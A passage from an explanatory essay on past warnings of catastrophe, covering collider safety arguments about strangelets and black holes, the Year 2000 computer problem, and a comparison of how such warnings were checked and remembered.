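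A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, and strangelets would have had some 10¹⁰ years to destroy them. If *p* is the probability that a single collision produces a dangerous strangelet, roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars per galaxy would explode each year. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and they would have noticed a new type that occurred half as often, or 0.0025 times a year. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the probability that RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would produce a dangerous strangelet must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

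This argument has a gap too. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last for more than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to stop and start growing at RHIC, and still decay long before a star could form around it. If strangelets are always slow and also short-lived, neither the lunar nor the stellar bound rules them out. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined further ways around the bounds but noted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments.

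The Brookhaven panel relied mainly on those theoretical arguments. A disaster would need four things to be true:

- **Strange matter is stable in bulk.** Nobody has found any in the universe, despite vigorous searches.
- **Very small lumps of it last long enough to stop.** Surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
- **Its stable form has a negative charge.** The heavier strange quarks should be slightly outnumbered, which leaves the charge positive.
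- **A collision can make it.** Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists have compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace.

For the last of these the panel made a rough calculation. Based on data from earlier experiments, it estimated that each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about fifty times rarer, and it assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons needs about 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a pair of particles to start from, which leaves 18 to add, so the odds are one in 50¹⁸ × 5²², or about one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. This estimate is only as reliable as the model, but the panel thought the model probably overstated the danger, because it assumed that the clump would turn into strange matter.

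### Kent on acceptable risk

The first version of the Brookhaven report, in October 1999, gave a bound of about one in ten thousand, ten times weaker than the later one. The panel described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, objected, the panel withdrew the phrase, revised its figures, and wrote that it did not attempt to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that Brookhaven never took the revised case back to the government or the public. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

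Kent also caught a mistake by Dar and colleagues, who had concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their upper bound, one disaster would be expected in that time, and the Earth would have about a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed. The lunar bounds have a similar problem. They correspond to one expected strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and at that rate the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Bounds with 95 per cent confidence would have to allow a risk about three times as high.

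His main objection was that nobody had compared the bounds with what was at stake. He multiplied them by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths:

- 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths, from the bound in Dar and colleagues
- 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60,000 deaths, from the weakest useful bound in the Brookhaven report

Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. But the calculation is standard in risk analysis, and Kent argued that it was, if anything, too lenient, because most people would rather accept a certain loss than a small chance of an enormous one with the same average size.

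He then looked for a limit that society already accepted. British rules for radioactive waste limited the risk of accidents that would kill around five people to about one in a million a year. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five, so the equivalent limit for a global catastrophe would be 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future people makes the limit stricter. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century, 10¹⁷ lives would be lost, which is 10 million times the present population. That would lower the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Compton's reported threshold for the atomic bomb, three in a million, is billions of times higher than either limit.

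Kent discussed several replies to his argument. Some people said he had ignored the benefits of the research. He partly agreed, but pointed out that nobody had defended RHIC by saying its benefits justified a real risk. Others feared that such strict limits would stop much of science. He answered that one could find out by trying the limits, and that physicists could have tightened the bounds with more theory and some cautious preliminary experiments. A third reply used the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent thought this irrational, because the existence of an unavoidable risk is no reason to add an avoidable one.

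These figures do not mean that RHIC was likely to kill anyone. Kent stressed that they were upper bounds, and that if current theory is correct, the risk was exactly zero. AI Impacts misses this distinction when it lists 2 × 10⁻⁸ as a risk that CERN's scientists considered acceptable. But Kent did show that the astronomical evidence alone could not establish that the risk from strangelets was low enough. Of the bounds above, only those for vacuum decay meet his limits.

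### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The LHC would collide protons at up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), 70 times the energy RHIC gave each pair. Some theorists had proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, into which gravity spreads. If they were right, gravity would be much stronger at very short distances than anyone had measured, and the LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes after all.

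Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off particles, a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. But nobody had observed this process, and critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed for the sake of argument that he was. Mangano worked at CERN, which had a stake in the answer, but other physicists could check the calculations.

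A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the LHC, by the formula above. Some 10²² collisions at that energy have occurred on Earth, compared with about 10¹⁷ that the LHC was due to produce. But black holes made by cosmic rays would move fast and could pass through the Earth unless something stopped them. Most would start with an electric charge, and charged particles lose energy as they pass through matter. The Earth would stop a charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Since both have survived, charged black holes pose no danger.

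Gravity would be almost the only force acting on a neutral black hole. If a cosmic ray made one, it would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and then fly off into space, but a few of those made in a collider might be slow enough for the Earth to capture. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't show whether neutral black holes made in a collider would be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano also couldn't use the method of Dar and colleagues, because neutral black holes from head-on collisions in space would escape from the galaxy.

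They first calculated how fast a captured black hole could grow, always assuming the fastest plausible rate. With four or more extra dimensions, it would take around 100 billion years to become dangerous, long after the Sun has died. With three, it would take at least 6 billion years. With two, however, it might take only tens of thousands of years, and in some versions with a single, strongly curved extra dimension it would take about 300,000.

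For these cases they needed an object dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole. They chose white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, which pack about the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. A white dwarf of one solar mass or slightly more could stop all the relevant black holes up to 14 TeV. Cosmic rays would have made thousands of these black holes inside it within 10 million years, even if the rays were all iron nuclei, which are less effective at producing them. A trapped black hole would consume the star in at most 80 million years, and typically about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth.

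Astronomers know of heavy white dwarfs much older than that. One, WD2159-754, has about 1.17 solar masses and is around 2.5 billion years old. Its magnetic field is also weak, which matters because a strong field would slow cosmic rays before they reached the surface.

Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and would stop a neutral black hole within a fraction of a millimetre, but their magnetic fields are so strong that few sufficiently energetic cosmic rays get through. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays would strike the ordinary star and make black holes there, and some of the neutral ones would fly through the magnetic field into the neutron star. This argument is weaker than the one from white dwarfs because it depends on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons, which astronomers did not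 know for certain.

The LHC would also collide lead nuclei, which reopened the question of strangelets. Dar and colleagues had already found that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC, which would weaken the ten-year bound to roughly one in a thousand. They recommended further work. The bound is weak mainly because it counts only collisions between the heaviest nuclei at the LHC's full energy. If iron makes strangelets as readily as lead, the bound tightens by about eleven orders of magnitude.

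### When the safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of anything so complicated, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why such a number cannot be taken at face value.

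A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical line means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of disaster is again one in a thousand. Then

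P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second part. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the answer would still have been one in a million.

Compton's figure could have reflected this doubt. Ord and colleagues divided its sources into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat, which was an error of theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a lithium reaction, which was an error of modelling. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

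To estimate how often arguments fail, they used several kinds of record. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. These figures come from medicine and biology, and physicists may do better. Most copying errors do not change a paper's conclusion, and neither did the panel's mistake about black holes at RHIC.

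Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound on the risk of a collider catastrophe. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the bound. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument did not allow for the fact that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on an incomplete argument.

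Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the total risk must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume that the chance of disaster given a flaw was that low without a separate argument, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final assessment of the risk.

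That last probability matters most. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, because the danger may be implausible even without the argument. For strangelets, four unlikely things would have to be true. If each had an independent one in a hundred chance, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻⁸ even without the cosmic-ray argument. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the second part of the formula would then be 10⁻¹¹, or less than a tenth of an expected death. But the four are probably not independent, since they all depend on the same theory of the forces between quarks, and one misunderstanding could make several of them more likely.

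Ord and colleagues answered four objections to their method:

- **Doubt could lower the risk as easily as raise it.** This is true of a risk of 50 per cent. When a report gives one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher.
- **Some doubt always remains, so no experiment could ever pass.** A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to fail. They praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers, so that if black holes don't evaporate, the argument from charge applies, and if that fails too, the white dwarfs remain.
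- **The method would forbid dropping a pencil.** Nobody has a mechanism by which a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel.
- **The method may itself be flawed.** Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is. The estimate in the example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The pencil objection resembles one that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by threatening ever larger harm. The objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could stop any project by claiming a big enough disaster. The answer to the pencil objection is weaker here, because a crank can always propose a mechanism. The formula doesn't determine whether that mechanism deserves study, so somebody still has to judge that.

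### Lawsuits and the record since

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case in September, holding that the American share in the project was too small for US environmental law to apply, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights had refused a similar group's request for an emergency order. None of these courts decided whether the physics was right.

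The LHC circulated its first beam on 10 September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault released tonnes of liquid helium and damaged dozens of magnets, shutting the machine down for more than a year. It began colliding protons in November 2009 and reached 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. It has produced more than 10¹⁶ proton collisions and has also collided lead nuclei since 2010. RHIC ran for about 25 years.

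No disaster followed, but that is weak evidence about a risk that everyone already agreed was small. Physicists at the LHC have searched since 2010 for the distinctive burst of many particles that an evaporating black hole would produce, and have found none. In the models they tested, this rules out black holes lighter than roughly 9 TeV, which makes it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes at all.

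## The Year 2000 computer problem

In the second half of the twentieth century, programmers usually stored a year as two digits, so that 99 stood for 1999. As 2000 approached, engineers and officials warned that many computers would read 00 as 1900, and that failures might spread through power, banking and defence systems in a single night. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Because there was almost no damage to measure, people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the warnings exaggerated the danger. The ozone layer is a clearer case of a prevented disaster, since scientists could measure the damage as it happened.

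### The date fault

The habit of storing years as two digits began when companies kept records on punched cards with room for 80 characters, and computer memory was expensive. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he ran the US Federal Reserve. Greenspan told Congress that he had been proud of the space he saved and never thought the programs would last more than a few years. Thomas led the Year 2000 work of the consulting firm Deloitte, so he has a stake in the view that the repairs mattered, but anyone can check his account of the faults.

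A program calculates an age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. With two-digit years, the calculation for someone born in 1935 was 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. The program might then print nonsense, drop the minus sign and treat a pensioner as a 35-year-old, or stop.

Interest goes wrong in the same way. Suppose a customer put $1,000 into an account in 1995 at 5 per cent simple interest a year. By 2000 the bank owes her five years' interest, or $250. A two-digit program would work out the time as 00 − 95 = −95 years, and the interest as

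$1,000 × 0.05 × (−95) = −$4,750

so it would take away more money than she had ever paid in.

The fault appeared before 2000 in calculations that spanned a hundred years or more. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to join a class of four-year-olds because her age had been calculated from two-digit years, as 92 − 88 = 4.

Two-digit years also caused sorting errors. Many programs stored dates in the order year, month, day, so 31 December 1999 was 991231 and 1 January 2000 was 000101. Because the second number is smaller, a payment made in January 2000 would be listed before those from the previous century. A card that expired in 2000 would appear to have expired in 1900.

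Some programmers had also used 99 as a code for the last record in a file. Others knew that century years are not usually leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, so their programs had no 29 February 2000.

The same fault could affect embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, traffic lights, lifts and factory machines. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, explain that such a device often measures time by subtracting one clock reading from another. If it was timing something at midnight, it would get an enormous or negative interval. A device that was switched off at midnight would work normally afterwards, because both readings would start with 00.

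Programmers could repair a program by adding the missing two digits to each year, or by "windowing", which meant treating years below 60, for example, as in the 2000s and the rest as in the 1900s. Either repair was easy to make for a single date, but programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of code and then test the whole system in case they had introduced new mistakes. The Union Pacific railway estimated that repairing its 12 million lines would take 200,000 working hours.

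### The fear of a chain of failures

Most software faults affect one system at a time, but the Year 2000 problem could affect many on the same night. A backup computer of the same design would fail along with the main one.

The fault could not spread between computers like a virus, but Brown and Campbell pointed out that one firm's breakdown could still stop another's work. If a credit-checking company's computer failed, shops might have to refuse valid cards. Telephone exchanges need electricity, power companies use telephone lines to run the grid, and banks need both. Yardeni (1998), in *Year 2000 Recession?*, called this the "Domino Effect" and listed nine networks that had to keep working, including electric power and military defence.

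People feared that a faulty missile-warning system might show a false attack, or go blank and leave commanders unsure whether an attack was under way. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work of more than 170 countries with United Nations and World Bank support, counted this among the serious risks. In December 1999 the United States brought Russian officers to an air base in Colorado, where they and American officers watched the same missile-warning data side by side over the New Year.

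Some of the evidence was alarming. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999. Nobody could get in or out through the security system, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A different date fault had already ruined equipment at an aluminium smelter in New Zealand. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the smelter's control software subtracted the day's number, 366, from 366 and got zero, which its programmers had not allowed for, and the system shut down.

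### Forecasts

Gary North, an American religious writer with a large website on the subject, expected the banks and the power grid to fail, and modern society to fail with them. Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, predicted a severe global recession. He put its chance at 30 per cent in July 1997, 40 per cent that November and 60 per cent in March 1998, after reading reports of slow progress from US government agencies. He admitted there was "nothing scientific" about these numbers. Forrester, a research firm, predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to the Archives of IT. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Robert Bennett, the Republican senator who chaired a special committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession.

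By late 1999 most official forecasts were much calmer, and nearly right. The consulting firm Gartner had raised alarms for years, but that August it predicted that the public would hardly notice the New Year's problems. In November Brown and Campbell expected at most a passing effect on American growth, and President Clinton told reporters he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* later reported that Australia's Treasury had seen a loss of business and consumer confidence as the greatest immediate threat.

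Anyone counting past alarms should say which Year 2000 forecast they mean. By December 1999, people who still expected a collapse were ignoring two years of repairs and tests.

### Spending

Nobody kept one overall account of the cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected several estimates. The table adds the Cooperation Center's figure and the range Brown and Campbell gave for their estimate.

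| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | United States | About 100 billion (50 to 150 billion) |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | 150 to 225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | World, private organisations only | About 200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
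| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 billion |

Spending estimates differ so much partly because companies often replaced old computers instead of repairing them. Some of the money bought equipment they would have needed within a few years anyway, and accountants could not easily say how much.

### What failed

The Senate committee found that organisations had reported hundreds of problems by the end of February 2000, and that none had caused serious disruption. It could not verify every report.

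- **Defence.** A ground station that processed data from American intelligence satellites failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. The Defense Department used backup procedures and restored full service on 3 January.
- **Air travel.** A system that warns of dangerous winds near runways failed at eight American sites for about two hours. It could have affected flights if the weather had been severe.
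- **Health insurance.** By mid-February the contractors who handle Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.
- **Nuclear power.** Seven American plants had minor faults in systems that did not affect safety. Plants in Japan had faults in monitoring and data systems.
- **Business.** About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down because their clocks read 1 January 1900. All the systems of the chocolate company Godiva failed, including the cash registers in its New York store, for up to three hours.

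The figures for defence, air travel and Medicare claims come from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some errors came from the repairs. In Milwaukee, an update meant to fix the dates filled the government pages of the telephone book with mistakes, and the company had to reprint those pages.

The worst known harm happened in Sheffield, England, where a hospital laboratory's computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. A mother's age affects her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and between January and May 2000 the laboratory gave about 150 women the wrong risk estimate. Two had abortions as a result. Four others, whom the laboratory had classed as low risk, gave birth to babies with the condition.

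### The case that the danger was exaggerated

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before the date change that it would be a non-event. His paper *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) compares places that prepared thoroughly with places that did not. Italy's national committee on the problem first met in February 1999. That November, a British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Eastern Europe and millions of small firms did very little to prepare. All of these places and firms had few failures. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) similarly contrasts Wall Street, which spent about $5 billion, with Russia, which spent almost nothing.

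The Cooperation Center calculated what 50 countries had spent on the problem, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but results differed far less than spending did.

Quiggin also argued that people could have predicted this. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of the failures would happen in 1999, as computers began handling dates in the following year, and 65 per cent in 2000 or later. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

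A best estimate of zero could still be wrong. If the expected number of critical failures for 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been five or six. The larger weakness of the estimate is that organisations had been repairing their systems for years by 1999. The absence of critical failures that year was a good reason to spend less in its last few months, but it doesn't show what unrepaired systems would have done.

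Quiggin recommended "fix on failure" for most systems, repairing only the critical ones in advance and the others if they broke. He thought managers rejected this because of their incentives. Someone who argued against repairs would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame, or a lawsuit, if anything broke. Someone who overspent could always say the repairs had worked. Umpleby reports a case that fits this explanation. The manager of a large British project expected the effects to be small but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get changes made.

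### The replies

**Countries that did little depended less on computers.** This is plausible for parts of Russia, where staff could go back to manual controls. Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, a rich country with many computers, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. The Cooperation Center's index also weakens this argument, because it already adjusts for the number of systems. But Quiggin also says that Italy repaired its critical systems, though less thoroughly than campaigners wanted. The comparison with Italy therefore supports repairing only the critical systems, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

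**Other people's repairs protected late starters.** Much of the world ran the same commercial software, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that suppliers sent corrected versions everywhere. Late starters also had better tools: a repair cost one or two dollars per line of code in 1996, but by the end automated programs did it for a few cents. Engineers in richer countries had by then found out which types of equipment were at risk, so nobody had to test them all again. Quiggin objects that this does not fit the earlier warnings that every device needed its own check, and asks why Australia did not wait as Italy did. He is right that many organisations would have saved money by waiting, but they could not all have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools and do the first tests.

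**People repaired failures quietly.** Bennett told the Senate that there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed to disclose it, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported some. In the United States, surveys before the New Year found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had date failures, nearly all of them unknown to the public. Quiggin argues that if firms could repair their failures before anyone noticed, waiting to fix systems until they failed was a sensible policy.

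Fixing computers after they fail works when the failure is obvious, such as when a cash register stops working. But the Sheffield laboratory's computer kept producing believable results, and nearly five months passed before anyone found the fault.

### Testing the repairs system by system

Comparing whole countries mixes these explanations together. Comparisons within one system are more useful, and the official reviews contain a few. Federal officials traced most of the misdated Medicare claims to doctors and hospitals that had not upgraded their computers. Card payments were charged twice at shops that had not installed a free software update. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts for the same reason. In each case the people who skipped the repair had the fault, so the repairs did prevent failures. These failures were inconvenient rather than disastrous, but nearly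 all the largest organisations, where a failure would have mattered most, had done the work. The share of critical federal government systems that were ready rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999.

Managers who had looked at their own code thought the same. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, Frank Petersmark of the insurer Amerisure said there was "no question" the code his team examined would have failed. He was defending his own budget, but programmers who worked on payrolls, pensions and medical laboratories have made similar claims.

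The fear of a general collapse depended mostly on embedded chips, but tests suggested that far fewer would fail than experts had first expected. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent to fail. By the last quarter of 1999 the tests pointed to 0.001 per cent. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that only 83 used dates, and that about three of those had a fault. Even when a chip did fail, it often just put the wrong date in a log while the machine kept working. The Cooperation Center regretted that people had too often failed to ask "So what?" about equipment that was not ready.

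On present evidence, the warning that power and telephone networks would collapse was sincere but false. Widespread errors in payrolls, benefits, billing and bank records were a real danger that repairs prevented. Nobody knows whether those errors would have caused a disaster for a whole society, because no large economy entered 2000 with its main business systems unrepaired.

### Whether it was worth the money

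Robin Guenier, who had run Taskforce 2000, compared the spending to fire insurance. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, blamed the media for stories about falling planes and melting reactors, and said that the real risk had always been the more ordinary one of errors in business systems. The insurance comparison is fair in that the absence of a disaster doesn't prove the money was wasted, but it doesn't show that the amount spent was right.

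Yardeni estimated that a recession like that of 1973–74 would cost the United States about $300 billion in lost output. By that estimate, the $100 billion of American repairs would have paid for themselves if they lowered the chance of such a recession by about 33 percentage points. A smaller reduction would have been enough if the repairs also prevented smaller losses, or if much of the money went on equipment that companies wanted anyway.

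Hardly anyone has tried to replace such guesses with evidence. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and published a 17-page report on the result, without a cost-benefit analysis. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem, and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

Researchers could have learnt a great deal by keeping unrepaired copies of important systems and running them with the clocks set to 2000. They will have another chance, because many older systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the total in a space that will be full on 19 January 2038.

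## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the seven warnings, only the one about chlorofluorocarbons identified a real danger to the whole planet. The seven are not a random sample, so they do not give a base rate of one in seven. People remember most of the other six because writers cite them as mistakes. The table compares all seven on the five questions for judging a warning.

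| Warning | Did anyone sincerely hold it? | Did they know the technology? | Could anyone check it then? | What settled it? | What would have happened without precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph wires move the poles | Probably not | No known believer | Yes | Simple physics | Nothing |
| Railways harm passengers and onlookers | Yes, except the "Bavarian report" | Some did | Partly | Inspections and accidents | More deaths, but no catastrophe |
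| An atomic bomb ignites the air | Yes, as a possibility | Yes | Yes, by calculation | Calculation and later measurements | Nothing |
| Altered bacteria cause an epidemic | Yes, as a possibility | Yes | Not at first | Experiments on volunteers and mice | Almost certainly no epidemic |
| CFCs destroy ozone | Yes | They knew the chemistry | Mostly | Measurements | Severe ozone loss |
| A collider destroys the Earth | Yes, some critics | Some did | Partly | Theory and astronomy | Nothing, on present knowledge |
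| Computers fail in 2000 | Yes | Programmers did | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Tests, repairs and time | Many business errors, probably no general collapse |

### Jokes, false alarms and prevented disasters

The story that telegraph wires would move the poles and the one about a Bavarian report on railway madness often appear in lists of past panics, but neither belongs in a count of warnings. Including them makes earlier generations look more easily frightened than they were.

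The burning atmosphere, the SV40 epidemic and the strangelet disaster were false alarms, but the scientists who raised them were mostly describing something they could not yet rule out. Teller asked a question, Berg's committee privately thought there was little or no risk, and Wilczek called his own scenario implausible. None of them predicted a disaster, so the lack of one did not prove them wrong. If ten experts each correctly warn that a different experiment has a 1 per cent chance of ending badly, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that none of the experiments will.

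The CFC warning looked much the same in 1974, when chemists who understood the reactions described a danger that nobody had yet seen. The difference emerged when others checked the warnings. Experiments with weakened bacteria ruled out several steps in the feared epidemic, and nitrogen nuclei turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed. For CFCs, balloon and laboratory measurements confirmed each step they could test, and although the forecast loss of ozone rose and fell for ten years, it never reached zero. Because the seven cases include only one true warning of this size, the contrast is suggestive at best.

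The railways and the Year 2000 problem each prompted several warnings, and some were more accurate than others. Tunnel smoke was dangerous mainly when trains stalled, and computer faults threatened payrolls and billing more than the power grid. Nobody knows how much damage unrepaired business systems would have done, and Johnston's warning about supersonic aircraft also remains unresolved.

Experts could also underestimate a danger, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb and the ozone forecasters of 1984 did.

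### Which warnings people remember

In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive. Newspapers called it "loony gas" because the poisoned men had hallucinated. The next year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. He was right, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. His warning is now part of the history of public health, so few people looking for examples of foolish fears will come across it, even though the name "loony gas" would fit among them.

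Collections of old clippings leave out warnings that proved correct and keep the amusing mistakes. They probably miss many false alarms too, since a dull, mistaken letter to an engineering journal is unlikely to be reprinted.

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that technological apocalypse became a popular fear only after the First World War, when trucks, machine guns and the prospect of worse weapons convinced writers and statesmen that the next war might end civilisation. He finds one near match before the war, the "coal question" of the 1860s, when some intellectuals worried that industry would collapse once the coal ran out. His evidence from after the war is good. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air power.

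The nineteenth-century cases mostly fit Landau-Taylor's dating, since the telegraph stories were jokes and the railway fears concerned people on or near trains. But the break was less sharp than he suggests. The coal question led to a royal commission that spent five years estimating Britain's reserves, and in 1908 H. G. Wells published *The War in the Air*, a novel in which a war of airships brings down civilisation. Landau-Taylor supports his dating with a handful of quotations and has not counted how often newspapers or books of each period expressed the fear.

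Baldwin's warning is also hard to classify as true or false, because he was right about the kind of harm and wrong about how far it would go. Bombers burned whole cities in the war that followed, but civilisation survived. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

In the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor also argues that modern Western societies have a lasting appetite for stories of technological doom, which activists feed with one scenario after another. This leads him to treat some warnings as failed prophecies even though people reduced the danger. He credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving pollution problems, yet also writes that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements. On climate, he mainly attacks the claim that the Earth will become uninhabitable.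 He describes the effects of several degrees of warming as "moderate problems", although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects severe harm at that level.

He treats nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, as largely discredited. One of his reasons is that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than models predicted. It did, but it also rose many kilometres as sunlight heated the soot in it, which is the effect the theory depends on. The decades since 1945 have not tested the theory, because they have not included a nuclear war.

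Landau-Taylor is more convincing on how such fears end. He thinks people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the argument for it. If he is right, the fact that a fear has faded is poor evidence that it was false.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and colleagues searched the literature and interviewed experts to find their 88 alleged regulatory false positives, most of them about health or the environment. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and on journal articles only when there were neither.

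Hansen and Tickner published the full list, which divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
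| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

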